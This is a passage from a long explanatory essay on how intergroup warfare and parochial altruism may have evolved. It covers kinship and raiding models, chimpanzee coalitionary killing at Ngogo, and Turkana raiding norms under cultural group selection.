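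These limits also depend on who controls the fighter's behavior. For mathematical convenience, Lehmann and Feldman let a father's genes determine how brave his sons are. A father is less closely related to his son than the son is to himself, so selection makes the father more willing to sacrifice the son than the son is to sacrifice himself. Lehmann and Feldman estimated that selection for bravery could be half as strong if sons followed their own genetic interests. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* extends this reasoning to mothers and to the genes a man inherits from each parent. An act of war can therefore serve one family member's genetic interests and harm another's.

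Whether selection for bravery weakens as groups grow depends on how the two groups' efforts determine the chance of winning. In the lottery contest, the chance depends on the ratio of the efforts. A group that spends 20 against 10 wins 67 percent of the time, but one that spends 1,010 against 1,000 wins only 50.2 percent. One brave person therefore makes little difference in a large war, and selection for bravery fades as groups grow. If the chance of winning depends instead on the difference between the efforts, an extra 10 units help equally in both wars. Lehmann found that selection for bravery is then just as strong in large groups as in small ones.

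Culture could also sustain bravery in large groups. Lehmann and Feldman noted that the same reasoning applies to learned traits that affect reproduction, if people copy each other without bias. Relatedness is then the chance that two members have learned the same variant, and that chance can remain substantial in groups of any size.

### Settling the losers' land or feeding the winners

Instead of taking over a defeated group, victors may seize its game or food stores and use them to raise more children at home. Lehmann compared this with conquest, assuming that both produced the same number of additional descendants and that the extra food lasted only one generation.

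Conquest favored both traits more strongly. Under conquest, the winners' additional young take places that belonged to strangers. When a group grows at home, its additional young compete with their own relatives for places in the next generation, when the group shrinks back to its usual size. If the losers keep most of their resources, the benefit of winning is smaller than under conquest by a factor of

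1 − (1 − m)².

This is 0.19 when 10 percent of the young migrate and 0.44 when 25 percent do. The same expression appears in the denominator of K, so the two cancel and leave (1 − m)/N, which is almost exactly what a fighter would gain in a group of strangers. Competition among relatives thus removes nearly all the advantage that relatedness would otherwise give.

The cancellation is exact only when little is at stake in each war. In Lehmann's numerical results for larger stakes, conquest still favored fighting more than growth at home did, but growth at home favored it more than this formula suggests. The comparison could also change if a captured water hole or fishing ground supported a larger group for many generations, because the additional descendants would not have to compete for the old number of places.

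### Raiders who live among peaceful neighbors

Mullon and Lehmann, in *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favors polymorphism in belligerence and bravery*, studied raids for food in more detail. Members of each group produce a shared resource that other groups may try to seize. People inherit four traits: how much they help produce the resource, how inclined they are to raid, and how much they invest in attack and in defense.

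In this model, raiding begins to spread when the chance of winning times the value of the other group's resource exceeds the cost of a fight. Helping makes war possible by producing resources worth stealing, but the risk of losing them to others discourages helping.

If fights are certain and attack and defense are equally costly and effective, investment in fighting can be compared directly with the self-interested benchmark. When everyone moves to a random group, members spend exactly the self-interested amount. With limited migration, they spend that amount times

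1 + (n − 1)(1 − m)/(n + 1 − m).

In the running example, with three people on each side and a prize of 60 for each winner, kinship raises effort from 5 to 7.3 when 10 percent of people migrate. In groups of 26 with 25 percent migration, members put in 70 percent more effort than they would out of self-interest alone. Effort stays below twice the self-interested level however little people migrate, because the additional children in turn compete with relatives. Kinship can therefore raise effort much more than Konrad and Morath's mechanism can, but in a group of 50 it still leaves effort far below the level that is best for the group, which is 50 times the self-interested level.

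Closer relatedness favors more helping, which enriches the group, but also more fighting, which wastes resources. When weapons and training for attack require little investment, raiding increases more than helping does, so groups of closer relatives all end up poorer.

Mullon and Lehmann also found that a population splits into two types if two fights in a generation are more than twice as burdensome as one. "Hawks" favor raiding and invest in attack, while "doves" do neither. Hawks do well when they are rare, because their groups raid groups of doves and are seldom raided themselves. As hawks become common, their groups more often fight twice, once as raiders and once as victims, and doves begin to do better.

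Simulations of 1,250 groups of eight people, none of them belligerent at first, confirmed this. Most groups came to contain both types, but chance made some groups more hawkish than others. The split depended on those differences between groups and was weak or absent when people mixed completely at random.

The doves invested about as much in defense as the hawks did, and helped their own group about as much. The types differed in helping only when the researchers assumed that traits useful in war got in the way of cooperation. Doves then produced most of the shared resource, while hawks contributed little to it and lived partly on plunder. In that version, the people most eager to attack outsiders are the least generous to their own group, which is the reverse of parochial altruism.

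Earlier models had not produced such a split. Mullon and Lehmann attribute this mainly to those models' assumption that belligerence has a fixed cost to the individual whether or not a raid takes place. In their own model, belligerence has a cost only when it leads to a fight.

Other work also suggests that attack and defense need separate explanations. In *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior During Violent Intergroup Conflict* (2013), Hannes Rusch objected that researchers often treat war as a symmetrical game and ignore the strategic differences between attacking and defending. In *The Two Sides of Warfare* (2014), he reported a simulation in which altruism was more likely to evolve for defense than for attack. The simulated groups occasionally settled into what he calls "tolerated intergroup theft."

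### Hidden benefits and hidden kinship

In a review of theories of parochial altruism, *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), Rusch warned of two ways to misread the most widely used models. Fighters may benefit directly from victory, which would make their behavior less altruistic than it looks. The models' assumptions about how often groups fight, and what happens when they do, may also make group members close relatives without the modelers intending it.

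The first warning applies to Bowles's calculations for Arnhem Land. Altruists there recovered nearly half of the highest tolerable cost, although his formula counts that benefit separately. Direct benefits cannot explain the fighting in Choi and Bowles's simulations.

Relatedness is a deeper source of disagreement. Choi and Bowles suggested, according to Lehmann and Feldman, that kin selection, the spread of genes through their effects on relatives, was not important for their results. Lehmann and Feldman concluded that it was crucial, especially when only women benefit from conquest. But Lehmann later showed that his condition agrees with the one Bowles published in 2006 if the victors replace the losers completely and groups do not share food or mates in ways that reduce the disadvantage of altruism. The two sides are largely describing the same process, one by comparing groups that have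 many altruists with groups that have few, and the other by considering how likely a fighter's companions are to carry his genes.

The amount of relatedness still matters. In groups of 26 with 25 percent migration, as in Choi and Bowles's simulation, Lehmann's formula gives a relatedness of about 0.05 even without war. Complete conquest leaves relatedness unchanged, and partial conquest lowers it by mixing two groups. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes an unlimited number of groups, whereas Choi and Bowles had only 20. But it is below the median of 0.076 that Bowles found in genetic data from recent foragers.

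Bowles's figure may be too high. *Genetic Differentiation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Chimpanzees and Humans* (Langergraber et al., 2011) measured genetic differences between groups in a large sample of human populations, chosen to avoid some problems with earlier estimates. The differences were smaller than those in previous tests of the theory, and no larger than those between groups of chimpanzees. The researchers also judged that the two species have similar levels of competition between groups. If so, war between genetically distinct groups cannot easily explain why people cooperate on a scale that chimpanzees do not. It could still have favored some willingness to fight in both species.

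### What the fighter brings home

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations* (1988) that selection could favor joining an attack even if some of the attackers were sure to die and none were related. For this to happen, the attackers must be confident of winning, nobody can know beforehand who will be killed, and the survivors must share the gains according to the risks each person took.

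The argument works best when men fight over mates. Suppose ten men from a group with ten women raid a neighboring group and abduct five women. If two of the raiders die, eight men are left with 15 women. If the men had stayed home, there would have been one woman per man. The raid raises the average to 1.5 women per man, counting all ten raiders, including the two who died. This average does not depend on how many raiders die, because the survivors father the children that the dead would have had. A man who cannot tell whether he will survive can therefore expect more children by joining the raid.

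He could expect even more by letting the others go without him. Suppose the other nine men achieve the same result and two of them die. The man who stayed at home would then be one of eight men in a group with 15 women, and with an equal share he could expect 1.9 women's worth of children. Each raider could expect about 1.5, because he might die in the raid. This is why Tooby and Cosmides required that men who take more risk receive more of the reward. Their explanation also applies poorly to desperate defenses and evenly matched battles, where people fight without any confidence of winning.

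Many societies reward warriors with praise, titles, a share of the plunder or better marriage prospects. Glowacki and Wrangham (2013), in *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare*, compared accounts of small-scale societies and found that more people died in conflict where warriors could gain more kinds of benefits. This is consistent with people needing larger rewards to take larger risks. But the rewards could also make wars more frequent, and the correlation does not show whether the rewards or the deaths came first.

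It is unclear whether such rewards lead to more children. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men in the Amazon who had taken part in a killing had more wives and children than other men. Critics replied that he had counted only living men and so left out fathers who had died early from violence. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, the most aggressive warriors had fewer surviving descendants than other men. Gavrilets and Fortunato (2014) cite this case in *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict* to support a different explanation.

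### When high rank brings high costs

Gavrilets and Fortunato asked which members fight when some receive much more of the prize than others. In their model, groups compete in a lottery contest, and the losers are likely to die out and be replaced by the winners' descendants. Chance assigns each person a rank, which determines their share of the prize. People inherit a separate level of effort for each rank they might hold.

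Everyone contributes when members share the prize equally, but lower-ranking members soon stop as shares become more unequal. In a group of two competing for a moderately valuable prize, the junior partner contributes nothing once their share falls below 25 percent. In a group of eight competing for a prize of the same value per person, an equal share would be 12.5 percent, and anyone with less than about 11.4 percent contributes nothing. The remaining contributors more than make up the difference, so total effort rises as fewer people contribute.

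Leaders can end up with fewer children than free-riders, even though they receive more of the prize. A defeat can end the whole group's line of descent, so leaders spend more than their share of the prize alone would justify. In contrast, the member who took 120 of the prize of 180 in the earlier example still came out ahead of the free-riders.

Gavrilets and Fortunato call this behavior "seemingly altruistic." A leader does worse than the followers but would do no better by cutting back. A leader's relevant competitors are the leaders of other groups, because genes for how hard a person fights at the highest rank have an effect only in people who hold that rank. The success of idle followers therefore does not help a gene for lazy leadership spread. Leaders put in no more effort than the self-interested benchmark, which is defined by a person's own expected descendants.

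The mechanism does not require kinship. In the model, keeping sons in their birth group while daughters move away raised effort by only about 30 percent. Mullon and Lehmann doubt the equations behind such figures because they found that the published formula for related groups failed several basic checks. For example, it did not match the formula for unrelated groups when relatedness was zero. They also identified errors in how the model counts descendants, so its exact numbers are less reliable than the general idea that people with more at stake contribute more effort.

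Observations of animals and people fit that idea. High-ranking female ring-tailed lemurs and blue monkeys do more than other females to defend feeding territories. Gavrilets and Fortunato note that the US Army's highest death rate in the Iraq War was among first and second lieutenants, who typically lead combat patrols. The lieutenants' death rate is weaker evidence, because they lead patrols under orders and their share of any victory is small.

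Gavrilets and Fortunato infer that hierarchical groups will tend to defeat egalitarian ones because inequality increases total effort. This probably holds only where a few highly motivated people can do most of the fighting, judging by the earlier contrast with Pandit and colleagues' model.

Leaders may also start wars whose burden falls on others. *Leaders of war* models groups with one leader and several followers that fight over natural resources. "Exploitative" leaders take most of the benefits and bear little of the burden, while "heroic" leaders bear more of the burden than their share of the benefits would justify. Small groups, low migration and frequent contact between groups increased competition and favored exploitative leaders. Relatedness is also highest in small groups with little migration, so the conditions that make followers most willing to sacrifice themselves can also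 favor leaders who exploit them.

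## Chimpanzee raids and the imbalance of power

Chimpanzees reduce the danger to every attacker by striking mostly when they greatly outnumber the victim, whereas a leader who leaves the fighting to his followers protects only himself. Chimpanzees live in communities that defend a shared territory, but during the day the members split into parties whose size and membership keep changing, a pattern biologists call fission-fusion. A chimpanzee feeding alone near the border may therefore run into a dozen males from the neighboring community.

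In *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, Wrangham (1999) used this pattern to build a general explanation, the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which he applied to humans as well as chimpanzees. According to the hypothesis, coalitions kill their neighbors if and only if the groups are hostile to each other and the odds are sometimes so uneven that one party can attack another with impunity. Selection then favors a tendency to seek out and kill rivals whenever the risk to the attackers is low enough.

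Watts and Mitani explained in *Boundary patrols and intergroup encounters in wild chimpanzees* (2001) that each death weakens the neighbors, and that dominance over them could later bring more food and therefore more births, as well as more mates for the males and greater safety.

### Why a cheap attack needs no altruism

Suppose a community has ten males, and the death of a rival is eventually worth 100 to each of them, whether or not he took part. If one more attacker raises the chance of a kill by 5 percentage points, his help is worth 5 to himself and 45 in total to the nine others. A self-interested male joins if he expects to lose less than 5 from the risk and effort. If he expects to lose between 5 and 50, the group as a whole gains when he joins but he is worse off, so only an altruist would join.

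Self-interest alone doesn't explain why the fighters in Choi and Bowles's model fight, but it probably does explain chimpanzee attacks. Some of the attackers hold the victim down while the others bite and beat it, so they run little risk of injury. If so, they put in no more effort than their own interests justify. Nor is the killing spite in the biologists' sense if the attackers end up with more offspring.

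Under Wrangham's hypothesis, attackers don't need to sacrifice themselves, but they are still tempted to free-ride because the numbers that make an attack safe also make each attacker less necessary. If eight males are almost sure to succeed, a ninth might raise the chance of success by only 1 percentage point, so a small disadvantage to joining could keep him at home.

### Patrols and playbacks

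Males often find their victims while patrolling. Watts and Mitani followed 52 patrols at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where the community had 24 adult males and at least 144 members in mid-1999. The males patrolled about once every ten days, in parties that averaged 13. They walked in single file near their territory's border, were unusually silent, rarely fed, and often stopped to look and listen.

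On 19 patrols, the chimpanzees heard or met neighbors. They attacked on seven of these, each time targeting females, some with young, who had no adult or adolescent males with them. Two of the attacks ended in the death of an infant. Patrols that attacked or approached had a median of 16 members, compared with 11 for those that fled or kept away, but this difference could be due to chance. The balance of power also depends on the size of the other party. The largest patrol, with 27 members, fled from the calls of what seemed to be another large party.

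Playback experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control the apparent number of intruders. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reports that when researchers played the call of one strange male, only parties with at least three adult males approached. In a similar experiment, parties with fewer males stayed silent. Other researchers combined playbacks with mathematical models and estimated that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by 1.5 to one. Two males facing one caller exceed that ratio, so their silence suggests extra caution, perhaps because a caller may have quiet companions.

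Unlike the groups in the lottery contest, chimpanzees can judge their chances of winning before a fight, and the weaker side can leave. Only about a quarter of encounters between communities involve physical contact.

Free-riding at Ngogo was limited. When other males in their party set out on patrol, males went along 77 percent of the time. Rank made no difference, and the longtime top male stayed behind on 10 of 25 occasions. These findings do not fit Gavrilets and Fortunato's prediction that high-ranking members contribute the most. Males who mated more often with experienced mothers patrolled somewhat more. But frequent and successful hunters also patrolled more, and once Watts and Mitani took hunting into account, mating success no longer helped explain how often males patrolled. Some males may be bolder or more skilled.

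Males at Ngogo, the larger community, each went on about 14 patrols a year, compared with about 10 at Taï in Ivory Coast, which had only about seven males. The average patrol included a smaller share of the males at Ngogo (39 percent, compared with 72 percent at Taï), but patrols were more frequent there.

### Killings across study sites

In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) pooled records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities to see whether such behavior is typical. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees in 15 of the 18 chimpanzee communities. Observers had seen 58 of these, inferred 41 from the evidence and suspected 53.

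In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred cases, the victim came from another community, although chimpanzees meet outsiders far less often than members of their own community. Males made up 92 percent of the attackers. In the 30 attacks between communities with known numbers on both sides, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one, and the ratio ranged from one to one up to 32 to one.

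The median fits the hypothesis well, though it does not by itself show that chimpanzees wait for good odds, because evenly matched fights might be common but rarely fatal. The playback experiments are better evidence of a deliberate choice.

Lemoine and colleagues cite an estimate, from nine communities, that attacks by other communities kill 69 to 287 chimpanzees per 100,000 each year, similar to rates in human societies that live by foraging or small-scale farming. Over a 25-year generation, that is about 2 to 7 percent of the population, a range that includes the 3.6 percent in Choi and Bowles's warlike state. Chimpanzee attackers take little risk but can still kill a comparable share of the population, so a high death rate among early humans would not show that their warriors were altruists.

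### Does human disturbance cause the killing?

Some researchers think that people have made ordinary chimpanzee aggression deadlier by clearing forest, hunting, spreading disease and giving chimpanzees food. Wilson and colleagues tested this with three measures: whether people had fed the community, how large the protected area was, and how disturbed the site's director judged it to be. They also considered three alternative factors: the number of adult males, population density, and whether the chimpanzees belonged to an eastern or western population.

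A statistical model with only the number of males and population density had 6.8 times as much support as one with the three measures of disturbance. The separate effects of males and density were less certain. When the researchers left out Ngogo, only density had a clear effect, and when they added suspected killings or bonobos, only the number of males did. No measure of disturbance had a clear effect in any version of the analysis.

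Wilson and colleagues also compared two extreme sites. Ngogo, where the forest is relatively undisturbed and nobody had fed the chimpanzees, had the highest rate of killing. Bossou in Guinea, the site people had altered most, had no killings. But Bossou is weak evidence, because its chimpanzees may have had no neighbors to attack. Human settlements surround them, and according to Lemoine and colleagues, nobody has seen them meet another community.

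In ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained*, researchers who disagree with the study's conclusion stress that chimpanzees adapt to a local history of habitat loss, crop raiding and poaching. One rating per site may miss much of that history. The finding about males and density doesn't show that killing benefits the killers, since more males living closer together would probably fight more even if nobody gained from it. To show a benefit, researchers need to know what happens to the killers' community afterward.

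### Land and births at Ngogo

Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzee community killed 21 neighbors, 13 of them to the northeast. In 2009 it moved into the area where those 13 had lived, which enlarged its territory by 6.4 square kilometers, or 22 percent. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported the expansion in 2010. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, were the first to check whether it led to more offspring.

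| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Infants' chance of dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Wood and colleagues found that the females' yearly chance of giving birth had risen 2.3-fold, after adjusting for their number and ages. The share of trees bearing fruit had not increased, so a general rise in the food supply was probably not the reason. More likely, the females had more land to feed on and fewer hostile neighbors to kill their infants.

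This is strong evidence that conquest can benefit the winners, but it comes from one expansion by one community, with no comparison group. Human influence is also hard to rule out entirely. Lemoine and colleagues point out that a community used to observers may have an advantage over neighbors who are not, since fear of humans could keep the neighbors from uniting against it. When Watts and Mitani described Ngogo, the community to its north, and probably northeast, was not used to people.

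The community's males fathered all the infants, so they gained along with the females. If two dozen males shared the 22 extra births equally, each would have had almost one more offspring. But a male who stayed at home would have lost only the part of that gain that depended on his own patrols. If each male contributed one twenty-fourth of the chance of expanding, his patrols brought him about 0.04 of an offspring over those three years. The gain would be larger if the land stayed useful for longer, but it has to outweigh the harm to him from a decade of patrols at about 14 a year. None of these studies measured whether patrolling reduced a male's reproductive success by less than he gained, so it is unclear whether he patrols more than self-interest would justify.

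### A community turns on itself

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, 2026) describes how the enlarged community later split gradually into two hostile groups. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), two clusters of chimpanzees began to avoid each other in 2015, a year after the deaths of several males who may have linked them. By 2018 they had become a Western group of 83 and a Central group of 107, with separate territories. Over the next six years, researchers recorded lethal attacks by the Western group on seven adult males and 17 infants of the Central group. National Geographic's *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* reports that another 14 chimpanzees have gone missing and may also be dead.

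Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split permanently only about once in 500 years. The one earlier report of a split comes from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where males of one faction killed all six males and one female of the other over four years, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. Researchers had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees, so human interference could be blamed, but nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo.

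The smaller group did the attacking, but this need not contradict the hypothesis, which concerns the number of chimpanzees present at an attack. A community of 83 can still send a large party against a lone victim. According to ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence*, the researchers think the Western chimpanzees' close and long-standing bonds gave them an advantage. Such bonds could keep males together in larger parties. Still, Central males must sometimes have had the chance to catch a Western chimpanzee alone, so opportunity does not explain why Western chimpanzees carried out all the known raids.

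The split also complicates the idea that chimpanzees direct their violence at strangers, because the attackers were killing former companions. Wilson and colleagues had noted that victims from other communities were unlikely to be close kin. But male chimpanzees stay in the community where they were born, so when a community splits, relatives may well end up on opposite sides.

Sandel infers that if broken relationships alone can lead to killing among animals without language, ethnicity or ideology, those three may be secondary causes of human conflict. The chimpanzees' split shows that groups can become enemies without such markers, but not how much the markers add to human conflict.

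### Does conflict strengthen cooperation?

Lemoine and colleagues use the term "parochial cooperation" instead of "parochial altruism" because they found no evidence that nonhuman animals sacrifice themselves in conflicts between groups. They still argue that hostility from other groups makes chimpanzees cooperate more closely with members of their own group.

At Taï, chimpanzees travel in larger parties during periods of intense conflict with neighbors, and aggression toward males within the community is lower when they take part in patrols and encounters. Captive chimpanzees also drew together when researchers simulated a threat from outsiders, which is the clearest evidence that the threat itself increases cohesion. Greater cohesion may or may not make chimpanzees more willing to bear costs for the group.

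Levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, also rise before and during patrols and encounters. The early rise suggests the hormone might help chimpanzees prepare to act together. But oxytocin also rises when they share food or hunt, so researchers cannot tell from the rise whether loyalty to companions or hostility to strangers motivates a patrol.

Cooperation within a group can also precede fighting between groups. Ngogo males patrolled more often with the males they groomed and supported in quarrels, and Taï chimpanzees of both sexes were more likely to join an encounter alongside maternal relatives or close partners. A male faces less danger when he can rely on his companions not to run away, so bonds can make fighting safer without making him more generous.

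Close-knit communities may also suffer fewer killings. Western chimpanzees, such as those at Taï, spend more time together than many eastern chimpanzees, and western females join patrols more often. Attackers therefore have fewer chances to catch a chimpanzee alone and attack it safely, and rates of killing are lower in the west. Lemoine and colleagues caution that causation could also run the other way, because lower danger could encourage more chimpanzees to take part.

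Members who never fight also benefit from a strong community. Taï females have shorter intervals between births when their community has more males. When pressure from neighbors is high, the intervals lengthen, and females who are pregnant then lose more infants. At Ngogo, a long-term study found that males with many offspring in the community were more likely to patrol, as expected if they act in their own interest. Some males with little to protect also patrolled. The researchers suggested that these males would benefit later from living in a larger group with more food, but did not measure those benefits.

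### Bonobos and the common ancestor

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing by bonobos in a combined 92 years of observation. After allowing for years of observation, eastern chimpanzees clearly killed more often than bonobos, but the difference between western chimpanzees and bonobos could have been due to chance.

Neighboring bonobo groups use much of the same land, often mix peacefully and share food. Females from different groups join forces against a common target. Stress hormones still rise when groups meet, and both sexes become more aggressive. In rare cases at Wamba, males from one group have jointly attacked males from another.

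Wrangham's hypothesis offers one explanation for the peace among bonobos. They travel in large, stable parties of both sexes, so attackers seldom find anyone alone. Lemoine and colleagues also mention female dominance and possibly weaker competition for food, which could reduce hostility between groups. Both of Wrangham's conditions therefore seem weaker in bonobos, and the comparison cannot show which matters more.

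Lemoine and colleagues infer from the three species that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably had the roots of parochial altruism, and that bonobos lost them. This requires one change, the loss in bonobos, whereas independent origins in humans and chimpanzees would require two. A difference of one change is weak evidence, especially for behavior that varies so much among populations of the same species. Lemoine and colleagues concede that the question may be impossible to settle.

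*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* describes the first lethal attack between communities that researchers have seen among savannah chimpanzees. The paper likewise concludes that we cannot know whether the similarity to humans is inherited. The attack took place in Tanzania's Issa Valley, an open, dry landscape like those where early human ancestors may have lived. It shows that chimpanzees can kill their neighbors in such a setting, but it does not show that those ancestors did the same.

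In *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (Weiler, 2014), the primatologist Frans de Waal accepted that chimpanzees are violent by nature, but noted that most people, most of the time, trade with their neighbors, marry them and hold parties with them. According to National Geographic (2010), Mitani thought the conquest at Ngogo probably revealed little about why humans go to war, and might reveal more about the origins of cooperation. Even if humans inherited a readiness to kill when killing is safe, that would explain ambushes better than evenly matched battles.

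## Norms that spread by competition between groups, from warriors to firms

The Turkana of northwestern Kenya are nomadic herders who raid their neighbors for cattle. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports that raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men in one part of their territory. Yet hundreds of men, most of them unrelated, join a single raid. Many anthropologists explain this willingness to risk death by cultural group selection, in which competition between groups spreads learned norms. A norm is a shared standard of behavior, and people disapprove of those who break it.

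### How a norm spreads

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, describes a process with two stages. Members of a group first come to behave alike because they copy the majority or people of high standing, and punish anyone who breaks the rules. Rewards and punishments can hold almost any behavior in place, useful or harmful, so different groups can settle on different norms. Groups whose norms help them compete then do better than the rest. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, list the ways a successful group's norms can spread. The group may destroy or outgrow its neighbors, they may copy it, or it may attract migrants who adopt its norms.

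Sanctions change what a self-interested member would do. In the running example, when all six people spend 15, a member who quits raises their expected payoff from 15 to 24. If the teammates fine quitters 10, quitting lowers it to 14 instead. Members now have a selfish reason to spend three times what they would spend without the fine, even if they feel neither altruism nor spite. But punishing also takes effort and benefits the whole group, so members may leave it to others.

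The amount of effort that successful norms demand depends on the number of groups. Suppose many groups meet in pairs, and norms spread from groups with higher average payoffs. If every other group demands an effort of 15 per member, a group that demands 30 wins two thirds of its contests, but its members expect a payoff of only 10 each instead of 15, so its norm does not spread. Now suppose there are only two groups, and the poorer one copies the richer. When one group raises its demand from 15 to 30, its own members' expected payoff falls to 10, but their rivals' falls to 5. The harsher norm spreads even though it has made everyone poorer. With two groups, a demand of 30 per member is stable. That is six times the self-interested level without sanctions, and it uses up the whole prize. This is Schaffer's small-population effect again, with groups in place of individuals.

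### Why newcomers don't blur the differences

Migration makes groups more alike genetically. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another carry a gene that half of the wider population carries. In each generation, newcomers from that population replace a quarter of each group. The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 percentage points to 45, then to 34, and after five generations to 14. If the trait is a norm instead, and newcomers adopt whatever most people around them do, the gap can stay at 60 points.

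Handley and Mathew measured such gaps with the statistic that Bowles used for genes, the share of all variation that lies between groups. For two groups of equal size, it is

(half the gap)² / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the average frequency of the trait. Gaps of 60 and 14 points around an average of 50 percent give 0.36 and 0.02.

Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from four herding peoples of Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, then measured the share of variation in answers that lay between groups rather than within them. Between pairs of these peoples, the average share ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. Between clans of the same people, or between territorial sections of the Turkana, it was at most 0.058. Handley and Mathew cite a genetic study of 27 neighboring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which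 the largest such share of genetic variation was 0.002. The two studies covered different peoples, but a difference of this size supports Bowles's point that war would select more strongly on customs than on genes.

The theory also predicts that people cooperate most readily with those who share their norms. To test this, Handley and Mathew told participants 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another people. When the cultural difference between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant approved of cooperating fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding predicted approval better than any other kind.

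This evidence is weaker than it looks. Four peoples make only six pairs, and cultural difference was so strongly correlated with geographic distance (0.93) that the effects of culture and distance are hard to separate. A long history of raiding could also have made the norms differ, instead of the norms determining whom people raid. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan. They are few and militarily weak, so they need the Samburu as friends. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm of cooperating with the Samburu by deliberation, which would not require any group to outcompete another.

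### Raids without generals

The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied how the Turkana raise large war parties without a central authority. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew spent nine and a half months doing fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, recruiting nomadic men who were visiting a town near the ethnic border. *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (Yirka, 2011) summarizes the results, which cover 88 recent raids. The raiding parties contained several hundred warriors who were neither relatives nor everyday companions.

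Interviews with 118 men showed that free-riding was common but did not stop the raids. At least one man deserted before the fighting began in 43 percent of raids, and someone behaved badly enough to deserve punishment in 45 percent. The community usually tied the offender to a tree and beat him, and could also fine him. Handley and Mathew add that men of the offender's own age group carry out the punishment, and that a coward may get less help when in need.

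The desertion figure is the share of raids with at least one deserter, so it can be high even if few men desert. If each man in a party of 300 decided independently, a desertion rate of about one man in 500 would be enough to produce it. The true rate could be higher, since some raids may have had many deserters, but large parties did set out and fight.

Mathew and Boyd concluded that punishment sustains cooperation in raids "at least in part." Yirka reports that the wish to avoid punishment appears to be enough by itself to make the men go. The study doesn't show this, because it has no comparison group of raiders who faced no sanctions, and the men may also go for the cattle that a successful raider brings home.

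The risks of raiding are real. *Little evidence that posttraumatic stress is associated with diurnal hormone dysregulation* (Zefferman, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey of men from the same Turkana community. The typical man had fought in three large battle raids, 72 percent said they had killed an enemy, and 26 percent had a visible bullet wound. About 28 percent had symptoms severe enough for a provisional diagnosis of posttraumatic stress disorder. The Turkana and their neighbors began to acquire firearms in the 1970s, so these figures are a poor guide to how deadly raiding was before then. They also don't show how much of the risk men take goes beyond self-interest. A man who would otherwise face a beating, a fine and the loss of his neighbors' help may be better off joining the raid, but nobody has measured whether he is.

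Turkana norms forbid a man to steal cattle from other Turkana, most of whom he will never meet, but encourage him to steal from other peoples. Mathew and Boyd found that the norms of war benefit the Turkana as a whole at the expense of smaller groups among them. They took this as evidence that selection has acted on whole peoples.

Smith doubts that the theory describes how such norms arise. Smith argues that people judge the norms they grow up with and try to reshape them to suit themselves, rather than simply absorbing them, and that in wartime what suits a person is often what helps the group. Handley and Mathew reply that herders know well how many men die, and that elders periodically try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still promote raiding. If people designed norms for their own benefit, they argue, people would have abolished raiding. But in this contest, as in the lottery contest,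 peace can be best for everyone and still be unstable, because one people can't end the raiding by changing only its own norms. Both theories would therefore predict that raiding persists.

### Trust in competitive industries

Firms offer a better test because researchers can observe how much competition each one faces. Firms also take in strangers, teach them how things are done, and go out of business if they fail. Francois and colleagues reasoned that if competition between groups keeps cooperative norms alive, people who work in more competitive industries should be more trusting. They measured trust with the standard survey question of whether people in general can be trusted. Earlier experiments had linked the answers both to people's own trustworthiness and to what they expect of others.

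The evidence begins with 614 American workers in 107 industries who answered the General Social Survey in 2004. The researchers measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that did not go to its 50 largest firms. That share was 87 percent for used-car dealers and 1.2 percent for companies that make chocolate from cacao beans. Where it was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 points more likely to say they usually trusted people, which implies a gap of about 16 points between the used-car dealers and the chocolate makers. The relationship hardly changed when the researchers controlled for income, education, job security, supervision, workplace size and how well colleagues got on. It was absent among people new to the labor market and grew with experience, which suggests that competitive industries do not simply attract trusting people.

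Changes in banking law provided a second test. From the mid-1970s, American states at different times lifted restrictions on where banks could open branches. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Francois and colleagues compared 17,455 survey answers from 41 states between 1973 and 1994. Trust showed no trend before a state let in banks from other states, stayed flat for three years afterward, and then began to climb. The estimated rise from a single reform ranges from about 1 to 1.6 percentage points a year. The researchers calculated a rise of 19 points in ten years for a state that enacted both main reforms at once.

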